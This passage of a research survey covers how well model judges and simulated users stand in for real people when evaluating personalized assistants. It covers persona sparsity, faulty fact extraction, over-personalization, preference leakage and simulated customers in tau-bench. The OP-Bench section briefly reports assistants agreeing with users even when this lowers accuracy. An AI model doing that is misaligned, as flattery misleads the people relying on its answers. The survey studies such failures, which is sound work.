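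*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) tested whether model judges could predict real people's choices. Researchers were already using such judges to score personalization. The judge received a person's profile, a question and two answers, and had to pick the answer that the person had preferred or given. GPT-4, the best of the four models tested, was right 72.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

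That average covers four very different tests. GPT-4 scored 94.6 percent on Reddit posts, 72.8 percent on PRISM, 63.5 percent on Americans' answers to opinion surveys, and 59.1 percent on people's reactions to distressing news stories. The Reddit test was easy because one of the two answers usually matched the profile outright. For example, a profile might mention a love of the outdoors, and only one answer would be about hiking. Dong and colleagues doubt that this test measures personalization. Without the Reddit test, GPT-4's average drops to 65 percent.

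They attribute much of the failure to what they call persona sparsity, meaning that a profile often lacks the facts needed to judge what the person would prefer. For example, knowing that someone is a doctor is little help in predicting what they like to drink.

They addressed this by having the judge rate its own certainty from 1 to 100 and relying only on judgments rated above 80. GPT-4's confident judgments were right about 90 percent of the time on PRISM and 80 percent on the opinion surveys. But they made up only 12 percent of the PRISM cases, 16 percent of the survey cases, and 4 of the 506 reactions to news stories. A benchmark that kept only the confident judgments would lose most of its data, including data on the people whose tastes are hardest to guess from a profile.

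A model judge can be both confident and correct on PRISM while knowing almost nothing about the user. When Dong and colleagues cut the profiles down to a single fact, the person's religion, GPT-4's confident judgments on the surveys fell from 480 to 10, as expected if the judge had been relying on the profile. On PRISM they fell only from 120 to 92, and 88 percent of them were still right. Dong and colleagues explain that one of the two PRISM answers was often plainly better, whoever was reading.

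GPT-4 predicted people's survey answers about as accurately as human annotators did. For 300 of the survey questions, three hired annotators read each profile and predicted the person's answer. Their majority vote was right 63.3 percent of the time and GPT-4 was right 62.3 percent of the time, a difference of three questions. Two annotators agreed with each other only about 60 percent of the time. GPT-4 could replace hired strangers in this task with little loss of accuracy, but both were wrong more than a third of the time.

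### Facts taken from real conversations

The profiles in that study came mostly from questionnaires. A working assistant has to build its profile from earlier chats, and it can make errors in the profile before it starts to answer. Zhang and colleagues measured these errors with 47 real users of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 30 synthetic users, ten each from PersonaLens, PrefEval and CUPID. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B extracted facts about each user. Three annotators then read the conversations and accepted, questioned or rejected 1,983 of these facts.

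The share they questioned or rejected was 22 percentage points higher for the real conversations. GPT-5.4 sorted the doubtful facts by type of error, and just over half were overgeneralizations. For example, Llama concluded from a single translation request that a user was learning French. A fifth lacked evidence. In another 16 percent, the model mistook the content of a task for a fact about the user. For example, it credited someone with five years in marketing because that experience appeared in a fictional cover letter.

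Preferences are probably easier to extract from synthetic conversations because those conversations are written to reveal them. When a model writes a chat for a persona who is learning French, a translation request is evidence of that hobby, but a real user who makes the same request may be translating a letter for a neighbor. The size of the gap between synthetic and real conversations is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed, but the same people judged both kinds, so their general strictness cannot explain it.

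This error can be at least partly repaired. Zhang and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on the annotators' decisions. It flagged 93 percent of the bad facts, but about four in ten of its flags were false alarms. In a trial with 250 facts, the extracting model revised the flagged ones, which raised the share that people accepted from 58 percent to more than 90 percent. The repair depended on human labels, which a fully synthetic benchmark doesn't have.

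A false fact in the profile also misleads the judge. If the profile wrongly lists French lessons, a judge that relies on it may reward an assistant for adding French vocabulary to a recipe.

### Which facts should affect the answer

A true fact about a user may still be irrelevant to a request. Zhang and colleagues paired facts about the WildChat users with 41 requests from another dataset, giving 3,969 combinations. Three people and five models labeled each combination by whether the fact should influence the answer. Each person labeled about 20 percent "yes", while the models labeled between 40 and 60 percent "yes".

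Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.43 between two people, 0.60 between two models, and 0.30 between a person and a model. A developer who checks a model judge only against another model could therefore overestimate how well its ratings match people's.

The figure of 0.30 is low partly because people and models mark facts at different rates. If a person marks 20 percent of the facts and a model marks 50 percent, they can agree on at most 70 percent of cases, and chance alone would give 50 percent. Kappa then cannot exceed (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, even if the model finds every fact that the person chose. The models mostly found the facts that people considered relevant but also selected many others. On a held-out set of requests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84 percent of the facts that most annotators had chosen, but those facts made up only 37 percent of its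 selections.

The wording of the task may have widened the gap. The instructions were to say yes if the fact would change the answer in any way, including its tone or examples, which, read literally, covers almost any fact. One small model, Qwen3-4B, labeled a user's creativity relevant to a question about music theory, with the explanation that the answer could mention composing. The annotators had the same instructions but apparently applied a stricter, unwritten standard of usefulness. Zhang and colleagues report that refining the prompt helped only slightly. Training Qwen3-4B on the human decisions helped much more, raising the proportion of its selections that people had also chosen from 27 to 61 percent.

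The annotators' screen showed the models' votes, which more likely pulled people toward the models than away from them, so annotators who hadn't seen the votes might have disagreed with the models even more. Zhang and colleagues had also chosen these three annotators after a pilot in which they agreed moderately well with one another, so 0.43 is a somewhat high estimate of how much people in general agree.

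Researchers call the needless or excessive use of personal information over-personalization. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) distinguishes between memories that an assistant should ignore, may use or must follow. For example, an assistant should ignore a user's taste for Sichuan food when answering a question about the weather, may consider it when ordering dinner, and must always follow the user's vegetarian diet when ordering.

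Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) wrote the 1,700 test questions in *OP-Bench*, with models' help, to measure three forms of over-personalization: bringing up personal facts that the question doesn't call for, agreeing with the user even when that makes the answer less accurate, and giving much the same answer to different questions. They tested six models with and without memory systems, which store facts about the user and add them to the prompt. Adding memory lowered a model's overall score by 26 to 61 percent.

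Some of this drop is unavoidable, because an assistant that knows nothing about a user can hardly mention her hobbies. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory and between 38 and 78 with it, depending on the memory system. But an assistant that remembers a user's love of cooking should still be able to explain a web protocol without mentioning cooking, so a good memory system should also score close to 100.

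Filters and instructions that made the assistants use their memories more sparingly improved OP-Bench scores by up to 20 percent, but the most effective ones often lowered performance by up to 8.5 percent on a separate test of how accurately the assistants remembered users. A benchmark that scores only recall, or only restraint, would favor an assistant that had traded one for the other. Hu and colleagues used models for most of their scoring, so their results show that over-personalization is common by their definition, but not how much it annoys users.

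### Naming a trait without adapting to it

For the writing stage, Zhang and colleagues gave five models only the facts that most annotators had judged relevant, so that earlier mistakes could not affect the answers. The annotators then compared each personalized answer with a generic one. For each relevant fact, they rated their preference given that fact, from 1 (strongly prefer the generic answer) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalized one).

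They rated 54.6 percent of the personalized answers no better than the generic ones. That figure includes ties, so it does not mean that personalizing usually made answers worse. The average rating was 3.18, slightly favoring personalization.

Suppose Ana, who likes short answers, asks what to cook tonight. One assistant opens with "Since you like to keep things brief, here's a quick idea!" and then writes a page and a half on the history and preparation of lentil curry. Another sends five lines without mentioning her preference. A judge that searches the text for signs of her profile will find them only in the long answer, which Ana would dislike.

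Zhang and colleagues call this failure mechanical attribute invocation. To see whether judges reward it, they had GPT-5.4 identify the answers that explicitly mentioned a user's trait, then compared their average ratings with those of the other answers. The annotators' averages for the two groups differed by only 0.03 points. Unlike the annotators, several open models rated the answers with explicit mentions higher, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them 0.39 points lower. The two groups contained different answers, so something other than the mention may explain part of these differences. A cleaner test would compare ratings of the same answer with and without an opening phrase that mentions the trait.

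All five models rated personalization more generously than the annotators did:

| Judge | Average rating, 1 to 5 | Spearman's rho with average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Three annotators | 3.18 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |

Llama's ratings had the highest correlation with human ratings but were also by far the most inflated. A developer could use Llama to rank answers about as well as with any of the other models, but would get a much too favorable result when using it to decide whether personalization was worth having. The paper's text says the proprietary models had the strongest correlations, which contradicts its table.

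The best model judges' scores correlated with the annotators' average rating at 0.38, while the annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.33. These figures are not directly comparable, because an average of three people's ratings is less noisy than one person's rating. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard estimate of how averaging improves reliability, allows a rough correction. It implies that a fourth annotator of the same kind would correlate with the average of the three at about 0.44, and that a perfect predictor of the annotators' shared opinion would reach about 0.77. The best model judges were therefore nearly as good as one more stranger, much as GPT-4 had been for Dong and colleagues, but far below the 0.77 that a perfect predictor would reach.

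The annotators may not have predicted the users' preferences well. The WildChat users never saw the answers, and they hadn't made the requests, which came from a different dataset. The three annotators had to imagine what a person with a certain trait would want. The 54.6 percent figure is good evidence that explicit personalization often fails to impress outsiders, but the real users might have liked it more or found it creepier.

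### Reports judged by the people they were for

Balepur and colleagues had users judge the results personalized for them. Their assistant, MyScholarQA, writes surveys of the scientific literature. It reads papers a researcher chooses and infers a profile of the researcher's knowledge, style and opinions. When the researcher asks a question, it proposes ways to tailor the report, such as adding a section on how to measure results. It then writes the report, following the proposals the researcher approves.

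The researchers first evaluated MyScholarQA using computer scientists' published papers in place of real users. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash served as the judge, after one researcher checked samples of its verdicts by hand. It rated 97 percent of the statements in the best model's profiles as consistent with the papers they cited. MyScholarQA's reports beat those of five other systems on three of five measures and came second on a fourth.

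The judge also preferred the personalized proposals to generic ones in 91 to 95 percent of comparisons, but five researchers who tried an early version of the system liked the two kinds about equally. The judge was checking the proposals against the profile, whereas the researchers were deciding what they wanted in a report. The early version and tiny sample make this only weak evidence that the judge and people differ, and all five researchers preferred the final personalized reports to generic ones.

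The main study consisted of 90-minute interviews with 21 computer scientists who regularly used such tools. Each brought five papers and three questions, and commented aloud while reviewing the profile, the proposals and the reports. They were satisfied with 73 percent of the items they judged. This doesn't measure the benefit of personalization, because they had no generic report to compare and some of the proposals were generic to begin with. The more useful result is the list of reasons for their dissatisfaction, of which nine were common:

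| Part of the output | Fault | Share of complaints about that part |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Terms or details that don't fit the user's field | 27.6% |
| Profile | A claim about all of the user's work that fits only some of it | 17.9% |
| Profile | A habit of the whole field presented as personal | 12.8% |
| Profile | A contrast that misdescribes the user | 12.2% |
| Proposal | Too narrow | 43.8% |
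| Proposal | Too far from the question | 23.6% |
| Report | Too vague | 38.0% |
| Report | Unwanted format or style | 25.3% |
| Report | Ignores part of an approved proposal | 22.8% |

Most of the nine complaints fall outside Balepur and colleagues' automatic metrics. They describe all nine as invisible to those metrics, which slightly overstates the gap, since they had already scored whether reports carried out the proposals and whether proposals conflicted with the question. Some of the rarer complaints depend on information that no text contains. Researchers objected to some profile statements that were true but described parts of their work they didn't care about, and they turned down some proposals because they doubted that the system could carry them out.

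The researchers then asked whether a model judge could have found these faults if told what to look for. For each fault, they collected the outputs that users had disliked for that reason. They matched each one with two outputs that the same user had liked, one chosen at random and the other for having the most similar style. Four models predicted whether the user had been satisfied, using the relevant papers and other context, a definition of the fault and six worked examples.

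Users had liked two thirds of the outputs in each set, so a program that always answered "satisfied" would be right 67 percent of the time. None of the four models did significantly better than this majority-class baseline on any fault. The results changed little when the models were given fewer worked examples or none, or when they were simply asked, without the definition, whether the user would be satisfied.

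This result counts strongly against using such judges as they are, but it doesn't show that their verdicts contain no information. If 30 of 90 outputs are disliked, a judge that catches 15 of them and wrongly flags 15 of the liked ones is right about 60 outputs, or 67 percent, the same as the baseline. But half of its flags are correct, compared with a third if it flagged outputs at random. A developer with time to review only 30 outputs would find 15 disliked ones by checking those the judge flagged, rather than the 10 or so expected from a random choice. The baseline flags nothing, so it wouldn't help the developer choose.

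The sets were also small, with a minimum of about 50 examples per fault. With 60 examples, a judge would need to get 47 right, or 78 percent, to beat the baseline in an ordinary one-sided test. Balepur and colleagues set a stricter threshold because they ran many tests at once. A moderately useful judge could therefore easily have failed. Pairing disliked outputs with liked ones in a similar style also made the task harder, although it prevented judges from succeeding on style alone.

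The study covers one system, one profession and four models without special training. Balepur and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more user feedback might do better. Some users also misjudged the reports. The system highlighted the passages where it followed a proposal, and when a highlight was missing, these users assumed that the content was missing too. The ratings therefore reflected users' satisfaction accurately but not always the quality of the report.

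### When related models write and judge

A model may also judge answers by its own writing habits. Zhang and colleagues ranked their five models by how often each explicitly mentioned users' traits when writing, and by how much it rewarded such mentions when judging. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.90. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at one extreme, mentioned traits in only 5 percent of its answers and marked other models down for mentioning them.

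With only five models, chance alone would produce a correlation of 0.90 or more about 4 percent of the time, since 5 of the 120 possible orderings reach that level. If the pattern is real, a benchmark that uses the same model to write and judge personalized answers is circular. A model that often opens with "Given your interest in machine learning" would give its own openings a high score, which would not show whether users like them.

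Training can pass such habits from one model to another. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. Each of the three large models then judged the students against one another in pairs.

The preference leakage score measures bias by comparing a student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge with its average win rate under both teachers in the pair. If a student wins 60 percent of comparisons under its own teacher and 40 percent under the other, the average is 50 percent, and the excess is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20 percent. The score is the average excess for the two students.

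For students based on Mistral 7B, a small model, the score was 23.6 percent when the teachers were GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4 percent when they were Llama and Gemini, and −0.1 percent when they were GPT-4o and Llama. A larger student showed the same pattern. Using the same model as teacher and judge therefore risks bias but does not always cause it. GPT-4o and Llama may be an exception because they already rated answers similarly, which would make each less likely to favor its own student.

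With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, the bias shrank as the judges became less closely related to them:

| Relation between the model that wrote the training data and the judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Different models from the same series | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

The judges favored their own students' answers even though they did little or no better than chance when asked to identify them. But a small classifier correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82 percent of the time, so the answers did carry traces of their teachers. In a later run with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic quirks cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. The bias was weakest for questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and stronger for subjective ones. Li and colleagues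 did not test personalization, but whether an answer suits a particular person is a highly subjective question.

However, when Dou and colleagues had five models rate documents that people had produced with nine different assistants, they saw no evidence that any model favored documents written with its own help. GPT-4o's ratings of these documents correlated with human ratings at 0.83. That is far higher than the 0.38 for Zhang and colleagues' best judge, but it was calculated from averages over groups of conversations.

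These findings are compatible, since Dou and colleagues tested whether a model favored itself, not whether it favored other models trained on its writing. Their assistants also had no user profile, so judges could not reward needless mentions of one. Li and colleagues found that leakage depends on how an assistant uses another model's text. When they put four sample answers in the student's prompt instead of training the student on them, the score was −2.7 percent.

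The risk for personalization is therefore greatest while an assistant is being developed. A company might train its assistant on thousands of conversations between simulated users and one model, then use the same model to judge the result. Li and colleagues found that the bias grew with the share of training data that came from the judge, with no threshold below which it disappeared. This risk is lower in PersonaLens because it tests finished assistants and supplies its model-written histories only through the prompt. A judge from another company would reduce the risk further but would not solve the problem Zhang and colleagues found in the relevance task, where ratings by models from different companies agreed with one another but not with human ratings.

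### Learning from a person's earlier judgments

If sparse profiles are the main obstacle, examples of a person's own judgments might help more than a description of the person. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 such judgments from 32 trained annotators. Each annotator compared pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, and could choose either answer or remain neutral. Afterward, annotators watched replays of their own sessions and explained their decisions aloud.

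A model then received one to eight of an annotator's past judgments and predicted new ones by the same person. In some versions it also received the spoken explanations, or a log of what the annotator had clicked on and for how long. Random guessing among the three options would be right a third of the time.

The best overall setup was Claude 3.5 Sonnet given eight of an annotator's judgments and their explanations. On harmlessness, it predicted 58.1 percent of the annotators' choices, up 9.9 points from 48.2 percent without personal data. On helpfulness, the gain was 5.8 points. Averaged over all the models and types of data, the gains were only 2.8 points for harmlessness and 1.4 for helpfulness.

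Explanations accounted for only part of the improvement. Adding them to the judgments raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 points on harmlessness and 3.6 on helpfulness. Explanations took about five times as long to collect as click logs, but the logs made predictions worse. An explanation such as "both answers are safe, but this one lectures me" gives the model a rule to apply to the next case. A log showing that someone spent eleven seconds on a paragraph is harder to interpret, because the person could have been interested, confused or distracted.

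The models learned something about the individuals, since replacing a person's examples with those of other annotators lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. But the method did not significantly outperform a rule that always predicts the person's most frequent choice. When an annotator disagrees with the majority, a judge has to know the person to predict their choice. In these cases, the models were correct only 36 to 37 percent of the time, barely more than the 33 percent expected from random guessing.

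He and colleagues used answers that no assistant had adapted to the annotators, so their results are about predicting personal taste, not yet about evaluating personalization. They also never asked anyone to judge the same pair twice, so the human ceiling, meaning how often annotators would agree with their own earlier choices, is unknown.

Some people were consistently harder to predict than others. Accuracy was lower for annotators who often disagreed with their colleagues. On helpfulness, it was also much lower for those who often chose neutral (a correlation of −0.89). A benchmark that relied on such judges would represent decisive people with common tastes better than people who are hesitant or have unusual tastes, even though those with unusual tastes have the most to gain from personalization.

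## Conversations in which people take the simulated user's place

A simulated user has to hold a conversation as well as judge the finished answer. The most direct way to check how well it converses is to give people the same tasks with the same assistants. Researchers have done this for math tutoring, writing, customer service and everyday planning.

### Simulated users before language models

Simulated users are much older than today's chatbots. Engineers who trained telephone booking systems used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favors those that earn a reward. This training required far more conversations than anyone could collect from callers, so the engineers wrote programs to play the caller. Jost Schatzmann and three colleagues surveyed these programs in 2006. The statistical ones used recorded calls to estimate how likely a caller was to respond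 to a question in a particular way. Schatzmann's group soon added the agenda-based simulator, which starts with a goal, such as finding the phone number of a cheap Italian restaurant, and a list of things left to say. The system's questions add items to the list or remove them until the goal is met.

These programs usually exchanged coded messages such as "price = cheap", so they did not need to sound human. Success was also easy to define, since the caller either got the phone number or didn't, but this did not measure whether the caller was satisfied. In 2021, Weiwei Sun and colleagues proposed simulating satisfaction too, by learning from dialogues that people had rated. Language models can now simulate both what users say and how satisfied they are, using ordinary sentences, which makes them more useful but much harder to check.

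### Simulated students and writers

For SimulatorArena, Dou and colleagues recruited 107 crowd workers, who held 909 conversations with nine assistants, 450 about math problems and 459 about a document they wanted to write. Participants chose their own problem or topic, because assigned ones tend to produce shallow conversations. At the end, they rated the assistant from 1 to 10.

GPT-4o then played the user in the same tasks. When its prompt described only the task, it wrote math messages of about 90 words, while the real students averaged 16. The researchers therefore gave it a profile of each participant. The profile described what the person knew or wanted, such as which math concepts a student struggled with or how formal a letter should be. It also described more than 25 habits of writing and interaction, such as making grammar mistakes, asking for clarification or expressing frustration.

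A second version of GPT-4o read the simulated conversations and rated the assistants on the same scale the participants used. The main results compare average ratings across 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type. The table shows Spearman's rho between simulated and human ratings for these groups, for single conversations, and for the nine assistants.

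| Simulated user's prompt | Math: single conversations | Math: 27 groups | Math: 9 assistants | Documents: single conversations | Documents: 27 groups | Documents: 9 assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Task and message length | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Task and interaction habits | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
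| Task and full profile | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

Dou and colleagues emphasize the gains in correlation across 27 groups, from 0.61 to 0.77 in math and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. These are real improvements over the basic prompt, but each higher figure comes from the profile that worked best for that task, out of eight versions tested on the same data. A full profile raised the math correlation only to 0.65. With 27 groups, the 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 is roughly 0.56 to 0.89, which is too wide to tell similar versions apart.

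For documents, most of the gain may come from message length rather than knowledge of the person. A simulated user given only a target range for message length reached 0.71, slightly higher than with the full profile. Long, fully explained requests probably make the task easier for every assistant, so shortening them could bring the ratings closer to people's without capturing anyone's tastes.

### What the correlations leave out

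Accuracy is much lower for single conversations, where the best profiles for the two tasks reached 0.36 and 0.33. For documents, that was a gain of only 0.02 over the basic prompt. In PRISM-X, too, simulated users matched the average ranking but usually missed the individual's favorite. Some of the shortfall is noise, since a single rating depends on mood and on how the conversation goes. Measuring how much would require people to repeat the same task.

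The test was also too easy, because GPT-4o extracted the profiles from the same conversations it then reproduced. If a student became frustrated because a weak assistant kept making mistakes, the profile could record frustration as a habit of the student. The simulated student would then be frustrated with that assistant too, which would raise the correlation without predicting anything. A better test would build the profile from a participant's other conversations, and the data for many participants already exist, since they held more than eight conversations each on average.

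One model simulated the users and another graded the conversations, so the correlation of 0.77 depends on both. When the grader rated the real conversations instead, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 for math tutoring and 0.89 for document writing. Replacing people with simulated users therefore lowered the correlation slightly in tutoring but considerably in writing, where users contribute more of the content.

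The simulated users did worst at ranking the nine assistants on documents, and such a ranking is what a developer would most want from the benchmark. Even with a full profile, the rank correlation was only 0.37. This is partly because people gave seven of the nine assistants nearly identical averages, between 8.45 and 8.82, which makes their order hard to reproduce. Phi-3 Medium, a small Microsoft model, was far behind at 5.92. Pearson's correlation, which gives weight to such large gaps, was 0.93.

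Dou and colleagues later used simulated users to test 18 assistants. On documents, 17 of them scored between 8.82 and 9.10, while Phi-3 Medium scored 5.57. Simulated users can evidently identify an assistant much worse than the rest, but these scores are little help in choosing among good ones.

### Real customers in τ-bench

Unlike tutoring and writing, the tasks in τ-bench, a widely used benchmark for customer service agents, have a single correct result. In one of its 165 tasks, a customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no keyboard fits the description, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. A language model receives these instructions and plays the customer. The agent can look up and change orders but has to follow the shop's policies. Afterward, a program checks whether the database matches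 the correct outcome, and the customer's opinion doesn't affect the score.

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play the customers, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three groups each worked through all the tasks, so the researchers could also compare people with each other. They then gave the same tasks to 31 simulated users, each a different language model.

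The User-Sim Index summarizes the results as the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four scores cover behavior: communication style, how the user spreads out information, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. Each behavior score averages several comparisons. For example, people included a polite expression such as "please" in 15.3 percent of their messages, and GPT-4o did so in 49 percent. The score for this comparison is twice the smaller figure divided by the sum of the two, or 30.6 / 64.3, which is 48 out of 100. The fifth score is 100 minus the calibration error, and the sixth measures how closely the simulated user's answers to a survey about the agent match people's.

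Groups of people scored 92.7 on the index when compared with one another, and the best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. These scores are averages, and a simulated user can do much better on some parts of the index than on others. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 on communication style, compared with 87.4 for people, but its calibration error was 9.6 points, close to the 8.1 points between groups of people. Developers who care only about success rates should therefore look at different parts of the index from those who want realistic messages.

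The agent completed 63.6 percent of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulated users, completing 77.8 percent with the easiest. One reason is that these simulated users cooperate too readily. In one task, a person who wanted to return an air purifier typed just "Daiki Johnson 80273" when the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o answered in full sentences and finished in three. Across all tasks, 29 percent of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1 percent of GPT-4o's.

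Simulated customers were also too forgiving. When the agent had the wrong flight booking, a real customer replied "No" and then wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, as the simulated customer, apologized for the confusion and told the agent to add three bags to the booking. Customer service is often difficult because people are impatient, vague or mistaken, and a customer this forgiving removes much of that difficulty.

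Simulated customers also rated the agent more favorably than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher by 55 percent of the scale for how human the agent seemed and by 18 percent for its overall performance. But GPT-5.1 was slightly less likely than people to consider the task completed. Because the differences go in both directions, subtracting the same amount from every score would not correct them.

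The benchmark's own definition of success measured satisfaction no better. People considered the task successful in 70.6 percent of the conversations that the program had marked as failures, and failed or only partly completed in a third of those it had marked as successes. The gap between 63.6 and 77.8 percent is therefore a difference in correct database entries, and is weak evidence of how many customers were happy.

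### Why the hardest tasks looked too hard

*Lost in Simulation*, by Seshadri and colleagues, reports a second human replication, with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o was the agent throughout. The researchers first tried four models as the simulated customer on all the retail tasks. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that changed its simulator between two versions of an agent could easily mistake that 9-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

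For the human test, the researchers chose 18 tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels. The levels, from 0 to 100 percent, were the agent's success rates over five trial runs with GPT-4o as the customer. With American participants, the calibration error was 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated customer, it succeeded with people 30.8 percent of the time. At the 60 percent level, it succeeded with people only 39.0 percent of the time.

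This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, who found that simulated users generally make agents look better. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two studies define difficulty. If the hardest level contains only tasks with a simulated success rate of zero, agents cannot do worse with people, so any success with people makes the simulated result an underestimate. For the same reason, any error in the simulated result on the easiest level must be an overestimate.

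Chance makes the effect stronger. An agent that solves a task 30 percent of the time has about a 17 percent chance of failing it five times in a row (0.7⁵). Some tasks therefore end up in the hardest level through bad luck, and the agent would probably do better on them in a second trial even with the same simulated customer. Zhou and colleagues defined difficulty by the agent's average success with all the simulated users, so luck affects their levels much less.

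The overestimate at the 60 percent level is more convincing, since people could have scored higher or lower there, although it is based on three tasks. The overall averages of the two studies also suggest an overestimate. On the 18 tasks, the simulated customer succeeded 50 percent of the time by design, and American participants succeeded 45.2 percent of the time. To test whether simulated users underestimate agents on hard tasks, researchers could sort the tasks using one set of runs and calculate the error from a new set.

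Some of the failures in conversations with people may come from role-playing. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the user alone in 62.2 percent of the human conversations and 40.0 percent of the simulated ones. The human participants had to remember an invented customer's order, preferences and backup plan. They also had none of their own money at stake, unlike the shoppers in studies that tie conversations to purchases. Someone returning their own air purifier might forget fewer details but might also be angrier.

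### Differences by dialect and age

The American participants were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent served the AAVE speakers worse, and the simulated customer represented them less accurately.

| Age | Success rate, Standard American English | Success rate, African American Vernacular English | Calibration error, Standard American English | Calibration error, African American Vernacular English |
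|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.7 | 20.3 |
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |

The gap in success between the two groups grew from 8 points among the youngest participants to 19 among the oldest. It remained significant after the researchers accounted for education, experience with AI and task difficulty. However, the oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people. Race and dialect also coincided in the sample, so the study cannot separate their effects.

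For speakers of Standard American English, the simulated customer's errors at different difficulty levels largely canceled out, so its average of 50 percent was almost exactly right. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, that average was about 11 points too high. An evaluation based on this simulated customer would therefore represent the first group's service fairly overall but hide how much worse the service is for the second group.

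Sampling noise alone does not explain the difference. With samples this small, even a perfect simulated customer would show an error of around 4 or 5 points, but this error would be about the same for both groups. Within a single age group, noise could add 8 points or more, so the calibration errors in the last three rows are too uncertain to show a trend with age.

The cause isn't obvious from the conversations. The two groups wrote messages of almost the same length, took about as many turns and were about equally polite. But the agent made more errors of detail for speakers of African American Vernacular English, such as choosing the right action but the wrong item.

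Changes to the simulated customer's prompt lowered the calibration error for some groups but raised it for others. When Seshadri and colleagues limited the customer's politeness, the error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Adding a typical first name and a home city to the prompt lowered the error by 7.9 points for Indian participants and raised it by 8.6 for Kenyans. The politeness limit also moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different difficulty level, so some of these changes may only reflect that regrouping.

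### From customer service to personalization

Both replications tested task completion rather than personalization. The customer's wishes came from a script, the agent had no profile to adapt to, and each task had a correct result. Ana's dinner differs in all three respects. The replications' success rates and calibration errors therefore cannot be applied to a benchmark such as PersonaLens.

The excessive cooperation probably carries over, and it could distort a comparison between assistants. An assistant that remembers Ana's diet has an advantage only if she doesn't mention it. If the simulated Ana opens with her diet, her job and the length of answer she likes, an assistant with no memory will have the same information. Both assistants will then look better than they would with the real Ana, but the benefit of personalization will look smaller. PersonaLens reduces this problem by forbidding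 its simulated user from naming specific preferences in the first message.

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) came closer to personalization. In 2,124 conversations, 146 people worked with an assistant to plan trips, meals, gifts or how to learn a new skill. Each participant filled in a profile with their personality, hobbies, spending habits and similar traits. GPT-4 wrote profiles in the same format for simulated users, who held another 1,856 conversations.

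People more often worked out a plan step by step, while simulated users tended to ask for the whole plan at once, except when choosing gifts. The two groups also differed in engagement, feedback, language and how readily they noticed made-up information. Their conversations were similar in usefulness and in whether they explored many options or one in depth.

The preference for a complete plan matters most for personalization. Someone who plans step by step reveals what they want by reacting to suggestions, and a good assistant can learn from those reactions. A simulated user who asks for everything at once gives the assistant fewer reactions to learn from.

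The comparison has several weaknesses. People talked to assistants from several companies, but simulated users talked only to GPT models. The simulated profiles weren't copies of the participants. Participants rated their own satisfaction, while outside annotators rated the simulated users' satisfaction, so the two sets of ratings measure different things. The study describes how people and simulated users behave, but because the assistants never saw the profiles, it cannot show whether both groups would value personalization equally.

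### Too much praise and too much information

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with the real users in 1,000 chatbot conversations on 16 subjects, from nutrition to job applications. They summarized each real user's task in a sentence and had seven simulated users attempt it with GPT-4o mini as the assistant. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. The six simulated users that relied on prompts alone wrote between 309 and 2,102. They also gave much more positive feedback and revealed more about their relationships, past and plans.

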